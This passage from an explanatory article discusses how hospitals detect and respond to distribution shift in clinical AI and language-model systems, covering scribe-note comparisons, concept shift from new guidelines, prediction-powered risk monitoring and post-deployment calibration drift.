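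The hospital can get closer to an answer by producing two notes from the same consultation. With consent, it could record 200 visits, have the doctors write their own notes before seeing any draft, and then run the scribe on the recordings. Suppose that heart failure appears in both notes for 18 visits, only in the scribe's note for 14, and only in the doctor's note for four. The scribe then mentions it in 16% of visits and the doctors in 11%. If the scribe and the doctor were equally likely to write the only mention, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. Differences between patients can't explain the gap, because both sets of notes cover the same visits.

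The experiment would still miss some effects of real use. A doctor who relies on a scribe may say more findings aloud so that the software can record them, and may correct its drafts less carefully on a busy day. The hospital would have to compare the doctors' notes with the scribe notes that doctors signed to capture the second effect.

### Matching a change to its date

A list of system changes is often the quickest way to find out why the notes changed. It should include new templates, scribe versions, laboratory kits, formulas, billing rules and opening hours, with the date each department adopted them. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log, MedLog, that records every use of a medical AI model, including the version and the time. Such a log would help hospitals whose vendors update a scribe without saying what they changed, as happened at UCSF.

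A matching date is stronger evidence when the change arrives at different times in different places. If cardiology starts using a new template in March and surgery in June, and each department's notes shift in the month it switched, a winter virus is an unlikely explanation. A single date for the whole hospital is weaker evidence because many other things may have happened that month.

Research databases often lack real dates. To protect privacy, the public version of MIMIC-III moves each patient's dates into the years 2100 to 2200 by a different random amount. Nestor and colleagues needed special permission to learn the real years. Without them, a researcher can't train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones, or tell when a shift happened.

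### Describing the change, then reading the notes

An alarm is easier to investigate if somebody can describe what changed. For structured data, Ji and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 2019 records from 2020 records, then tested whether each feature it used had changed in frequency. They found 781 that had, too many to investigate one by one, so they looked for clinical patterns such as fewer office visits and more telemedicine.

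The equivalent for text is semantic characterisation, in which a person or a language model proposes differences in ordinary language, such as "the note describes swollen ankles". Zhou and colleagues' monitor did this with yes-or-no questions about doctors' edits. To avoid describing chance patterns, a hospital can use half of the notes to propose questions and the other half to test them. It also has to correct for the number of questions it tests, just as a monitor has to correct for repeated tests.

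A language model's answers about patient records can be unreliable when a question requires interpretation. Noori and colleagues logged a model that answered questions about patient records in San Diego for reports on sepsis care. Repeated runs agreed 98.9% of the time on whether the patient had refused treatment, but only 86.4% on identifying infections. Frequent disagreement between runs is a reason to have people check the answers, although consistent answers can also be wrong.

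Even a correct description of how the notes changed does not establish why they changed. More notes about swollen ankles could mean that more patients have heart failure, or that the scribe keeps a detail that doctors used to omit. Suppose reviewers read 50 randomly chosen scribe notes that mention heart failure for patients whose earlier notes did not. They find that in 30 cases, an older heart scan already showed the disease. Eight of the mentions are new diagnoses supported by tests, seven are statements that the patient does not have heart failure or references to a relative, and five have no support anywhere in the record.

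This sample would suggest that under-recording was the main reason for the rise, with some upcoding or error. Five of the 50 notes (10%) lack support, but with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The reviewers should also read 50 first mentions of heart failure from notes written without the scribe. If four of those also lack support, the five scribe notes are weak evidence of upcoding.

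## Does a detected shift mean that the model has got worse?

A hospital that knows why its notes changed still doesn't know whether its language model makes more mistakes on the new notes. Either the notes or the error rate can change without the other, so there are four possible cases. The examples in the table assume a model that reads clinic notes and lists each patient's diagnoses.

| | Error rate has not risen | Error rate has risen |
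|---|---|---|
| **Notes have changed** | Harmless shift: a new template rearranges every note, but the model still finds the diagnoses | Harmful shift: the children's ward starts using the model, which often misreads children's notes |
| **Notes have not changed** | An ordinary week | A new guideline redefines a disease, and the model still applies the old definition |

An alarm based only on the notes may go off for both the new template and the children's ward, without showing which one is harmful. It will not go off for the new guideline.

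### When the right answer changes

Suppose a guideline lowers the systolic blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension from 140 to 130. Under the old threshold, a model classified 1,000 clinic notes correctly, 150 of which record a pressure between 130 and 139. Under the new threshold, the model is wrong about those 150, an error rate of 15%, but every novelty score is the same because the notes have not changed. This is pure concept shift, and Dolin and colleagues list new medical guidelines among its causes.

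The notes may change later, as doctors start to write "hypertension" about patients with a pressure of 135. A stream monitor could then raise an alarm, but the alarm would come late, and the model is more likely to get the notes that triggered it right, because they now contain the diagnosis. A member of staff who reads new guidelines as they are published is a better safeguard than any monitor of the notes.

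### Can the size of a shift predict lost accuracy?

If larger shifts reliably caused more errors, a hospital could measure the distance between old and new notes instead of checking the model's answers. Liu, He and Huang (2024) tested this idea in *Time Matters* on three biomedical tasks. The models assigned diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from 2008 to 2019, marked protein names in research texts, and answered biomedical questions from 2013 to 2023. They divided each task's data into four periods, trained a model on each period and tested it on all four. They measured the loss in performance by comparing a model trained on another period with one trained on the same period as the test data.

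The table shows how strongly the similarity between two periods correlated with performance. Word overlap is the share of the combined vocabulary that both periods use. TF-IDF gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare elsewhere. The last three rows compare the average embeddings of the two periods.

| Measure of similarity | Discharge summaries | Protein names | Questions |
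|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| TF-IDF | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder (general) | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Sentence-BERT (general) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| MedCPT (biomedical) | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

On the long discharge summaries, Sentence-BERT and MedCPT tracked the losses better than either word measure, but the Universal Sentence Encoder did not. On protein names, TF-IDF did about as well as the embeddings, and only simple word overlap did worse. In *How different is different?*, Li and Groth (2024) compared 12 datasets for tagging names and similar items, including one of clinical notes. They concluded that sentence embeddings gave better information about shifts than word frequencies, so the evidence on this kind of tagging is mixed.

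These correlations are high, but each comes from only four periods, or at most 16 combinations of training and test data. The four protein "periods" were also separate research competitions, two of them from 2011, on subjects such as infectious diseases, so much of the difference between them may be due to subject rather than time.

A more basic limit is that the distance between two periods is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict a loss that occurs in only one. In the question-answering results, models trained on early questions did worse on later ones, but models trained on later questions did not do significantly worse on early ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to COVID-19, which was absent from the early models' training data.

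### Correlations that include unchanged data

Cornelius and Rinaldi studied the removal of personal details, which matters for sharing notes. They trained small models to find addresses, contact details, dates and names, using synthetic notes, a synthetic privacy collection called Ai4Privacy and a set of legal texts. They then tested the models on these collections and on real clinical notes, and compared 24 distance measures with the loss in F1 score.

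Differences in the frequencies of single words and of word pairs correlated most strongly with lost performance, at 0.54, which accounts for about 29% of the variation in losses. Several embedding measures, including MMD, reached about 0.50. In further experiments that varied the training data, the correlation for vocabulary overlap was −0.78, so more overlap went with smaller losses.

The main correlations combine tests on familiar collections with tests on unfamiliar ones, which can make distance look more useful than it is. Suppose four unfamiliar collections have distances of 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, and cause losses of 20, 40, 20 and 40 points, so that distance and loss are unrelated among them. If we add four familiar collections with a distance of 0 and a loss of 0, the correlation across all eight is 0.87. This correlation reflects the fact that unfamiliar collections cause losses and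 familiar ones don't. A hospital that has already detected a shift wants to know how large the loss will be, and distance doesn't help predict that in this example.

The distance between two collections of text is also the same whichever detail the model has to find, but the model's performance can vary with the detail. Models trained on 20,000 texts from Ai4Privacy had an F1 score of 0.64 for names in the real clinical notes but only 0.10 for contact details.

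### Two shifts in emergency calls

*dashi* is free software for finding shifts and measuring their effect on simple predictive models. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) applied it to 2,574,230 emergency incidents in the Valencia region of Spain from 2014 to 2025. The task was to predict from the dispatcher's notes whether a patient's life was in immediate danger. *dashi* accepts only tables, so the team first turned the notes into embeddings with BioLORD-2023, a separate biomedical language model. They then used *dashi* to compare the embeddings' distributions month by month, and to test models trained on successively longer histories on data from each year.

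The notes changed abruptly at the end of 2014, when the service introduced new protocols and a new system for storing information. The model trained only on notes from 2014, the first year, had the lowest scores on notes from later years. It also had the least training data, because each later model added a year of notes to the previous model's training data, so the old format may not explain the whole difference.

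The notes changed again in March 2020, though less strongly. This time performance rose, and all the models did unusually well on calls from 2020. Fernández-Narro and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 lockdown reduced the variety of injuries and routine emergencies, which made the remaining calls easier to classify. They haven't established what caused the change in the notes. They show the results as colour maps and give no correlation between distance and performance, but the two events show that a visible shift can accompany either worse or better predictions.

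### A separate test for lost performance

Dolin and colleagues make the case for testing performance separately from the data. They object that current checks on clinical AI are often manual, sporadic and based on averages, so patients may come to harm before clinicians notice a decline. Their alternative is a formal test with stated error rates, which a regulator can inspect and another team can repeat. If M₀ is a model's performance before deployment and M₁ its performance now, the test asks whether

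M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where τ is the largest loss that the hospital will tolerate. If accuracy was 92% and τ is three percentage points, a fall to 90% is acceptable even when it is statistically certain, but a fall to 87% is not. A hospital can also set a fixed minimum, such as 85%, so that it doesn't accept a series of small losses by resetting the baseline each time.

An average can hide a harmful change in one group. Suppose a model is right for 90% of adults and 90% of children, and children make up 10% of the patients. If accuracy rises to 91% for adults and falls to 81% for children, overall accuracy is still 90%. Dolin and colleagues therefore also propose testing whether the pattern of right and wrong answers across patients has changed.

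Their scheme tests for lost performance only after it has detected a shift. A hospital that looked for shifts only in the notes would never run that test after the blood pressure guideline. The scheme also includes a test for concept shift, but it requires correct answers, known as labels, for recent patients. Hospitals therefore have to run some checks against labels on a fixed schedule, whether or not an alarm has gone off.

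### Correcting a second model with a few labels

Labels are expensive because a clinician usually has to read the note. A second language model can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that combines clinicians' labels with the second model's judgements. The method bases its alarm on risk, meaning the average error, rather than on how unusual the notes are.

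1. Before deployment, the hospital estimates the model's normal error rate and calculates an upper bound U₀ on it.
2. At each step after deployment, it collects a few labelled cases and a larger number of unlabelled ones from the same stream.
3. A second model answers all of them. Where its answer differs from the deployed model's, it has in effect judged the deployed model wrong.
4. The program estimates the error rate as

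   η × (share of unlabelled cases judged wrong) + (share of labelled cases really wrong) − η × (share of labelled cases judged wrong),

   where η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.
5. It averages these estimates over all the steps so far and calculates a lower bound L_t on the true average.
6. It raises an alarm when L_t is greater than U₀ plus a tolerance.

Suppose the second model marks 12% of 1,000 unlabelled answers as wrong. Staff check another 100 answers and find nine errors, but the second model marks 14 as wrong. With η = 1, the estimate is 12% + 9% − 14% = 7%. The formula subtracts five points because the second model overstated the error rate by that much on the answers staff checked.

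The benefit depends on whether the second model flags the same errors as the staff. The standard errors below assume 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, with 10% of answers actually wrong and 10% flagged as wrong by the second model.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3.0 points |
| Second model finds eight in ten errors, η = 1 | 2.2 points |
| Second model guesses at random, η = 1 | 4.3 points |

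The good second model improves the estimate about as much as 84 extra labels would. The random one makes the estimate worse than labels alone, because it adds noise without information. The program can avoid this by choosing η from earlier data. In these examples, the best η is about 0.7 for the good model and 0 for the random one, and at 0 the estimate uses only the labels.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however poor the second model is. This is stricter than an ARL0 guarantee, which allows false alarms if they are rare enough. But in most of their experiments the limit was 25%, which a hospital may find too high. The proof assumes that the labelled cases are a fair sample of the stream, so the correction will be wrong if staff label only cases that led to complaints.

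The running average can also respond slowly to a late change. Suppose the error rate is 6% for 300 days and then jumps to 16%. With a tolerance of three percentage points, the alarm threshold is 9%, and the running average takes 129 days after the jump to pass it, even if the hospital knows every error. Restarting the monitor periodically would shorten this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

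### How much does a better second model help?

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba. It answered questions from several collections, two of them medical. Each step supplied one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. At step 200, they introduced harder questions that a larger model had also failed to answer.

The true average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. In the main comparison, the method raised its alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the labels did so at about step 530. The table gives the average alarm step with different second models.

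| Second model | η fixed at 1 | η chosen from earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the weakest second model and a fixed η, the method gained almost nothing over labels alone. With GPT-4.1 and an adjustable η, it cut the delay between step 280 and the alarm from about 250 steps to 170. Each step needs one labelled question, so a hospital that labels one note a day would still wait almost six months for the alarm, and one that labels ten a day would wait 17 days.

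In a test on images that gradually became noisier, the true average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only labels did so at about step 800. A method that used no new labels raised no alarm before the experiment ended.

In an experiment closer to the subject of out-of-distribution text, Zhang and colleagues first gave MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, medical questions, then gradually mixed in questions from another field. The second model was a general-purpose one, and the combined method again raised its alarm earlier than labels alone. All of these tests used questions with definite answers, not hospital notes.

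### Generated text needs a definition of error

Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to models that predict something, such as a diagnosis or a risk. They acknowledge that it does not yet cover generative systems. The prompts for these systems change, their output varies between runs and may contain invented facts, and the text they produce can feed back into later data. This is a large gap for hospitals, because summaries and draft letters are among their main uses of language models.

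Prediction-powered monitoring could cover some of these uses if the hospital scored each output between 0 and 1. Staff could score a summary as 1 if it leaves out or invents something that would change the patient's treatment, and as 0 otherwise. The result would depend heavily on that definition, as it did when Fox and colleagues varied the instructions to reviewers of AI scribe notes. The instructions have to stay the same before and after deployment, or a change in reviewing will look like a change in the model.

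Staff should also score the output the clinician received, because rerunning the model may produce a different summary. If several tasks share a function such as summarising, staff could pool their results, as in capability-based monitoring, to get more labelled cases for each estimate.

### Four clinical systems that nobody adjusted

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The systems predicted inpatient deterioration, sepsis, a diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and bad outcomes after a scan. The study does not describe any of them as a language model, but it shows how performance changed during routine use.

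The table shows AUROC, which here measures how well a system ranks patients by risk, and the calibration slope, which measures whether the predicted risks are too extreme. The ideal slope is 1. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, a predicted risk of 80% would correspond to a true risk of about 73%, and a predicted risk of 5% to about 11%.

| System | AUROC: before, first six months, later | Slope: before, first six months, later |
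|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the deterioration and sepsis systems, calibration worsened within six months while the ranking of patients barely changed. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late, although a wrong risk estimate can put a patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold before AUROC falls. Kopanitsa reports that calibration generally worsened before AUROC across the systems, but the scan system fits this pattern less well, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1.

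Missing and late inputs tracked the loss of calibration better than patients' characteristics did. When Kopanitsa repeated the analysis, leaving out one system each time, workflow measures such as missing data explained an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for patient measures. These are associations from only four systems in one organisation, but they still support checking for simple faults first, such as notes that reach the model before the laboratory results do.

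Signals of this kind are available immediately, while the correct answers took one to three days to arrive for deterioration and up to eight weeks for outpatient diagnoses. Those answers can also be misleading once staff act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deterioration, and staff respond by treating them early, which prevents 15 of the 40 expected cases. Only 25 patients deteriorate, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

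The study excluded retrained or otherwise altered systems. It therefore shows what can happen when a hospital leaves a model unchanged, but not whether an earlier response would have prevented the decline. Kopanitsa proposes a sequence of responses, from investigating operational signals to suspending the model, but did not test it.

### What should an alarm trigger?

A reasonable response depends on what the alarm measured and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

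| Event | First response | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|
| One note has a high novelty score | A person reads the note and checks or withholds the model's output | Similar notes keep arriving |
| The stream of notes has changed | Staff look for the cause and check a labelled sample | Errors exceed the tolerated level |
| The error monitor raises an alarm | The hospital suspends the affected use, or requires a person to approve every output | The model can return only after revalidation |
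| A guideline or the model itself changes, without an alarm | Staff retest the model on the cases affected before relying on it again | The model fails the retest |

Reading one strange note protects one patient, but it reveals little about the model's overall error rate. To estimate that rate, staff need a random sample of recent notes, including those that set off no alarm. Suppose the normal error rate is 5% and staff audit 200 notes. If the rate had not changed, they would find 16 or more errors only about 4% of the time, so 16 is a sensible limit. If the rate had doubled to 10%, they would reach that limit about 86% of the time. If it had risen only to 7%, they would reach it about a third of the time, so finding fewer than 16 errors does not rule out a smaller decline.

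When an alarm points to a particular ward, the hospital should also sample that ward's notes separately. A random sample of 200 notes would contain only about ten from a ward that writes 5% of all notes, too few to estimate its error rate.

For an abrupt shift after deployment, Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend an urgent review and, if necessary, restricting or freezing automated use until the hospital has re-established that the model is safe. In their results for 2020, however, the inputs had changed but the predictions had improved, which is a good reason not to freeze a model for a change in inputs alone. Suspending a model also means that staff must take over its work, and they may make mistakes too. The hospital can reasonably wait for the audit if the model only drafts routine letters, but if it suggests drug doses, the hospital should require a person to check every dose during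 the audit.

Revalidation should address the reason for the suspension. If laboratory results were arriving late, the hospital should repair the data feed before anyone retrains the model. If a guideline changed, the hospital needs test cases labelled under the new rule, especially cases whose correct answer has changed. In the blood pressure example, these are the 150 patients with readings between 130 and 139. A random sample of 200 notes would include about 30 of them. If the hospital reused a test set from the previous year, the model's wrong answers would still count as correct because the labels follow the old rule.
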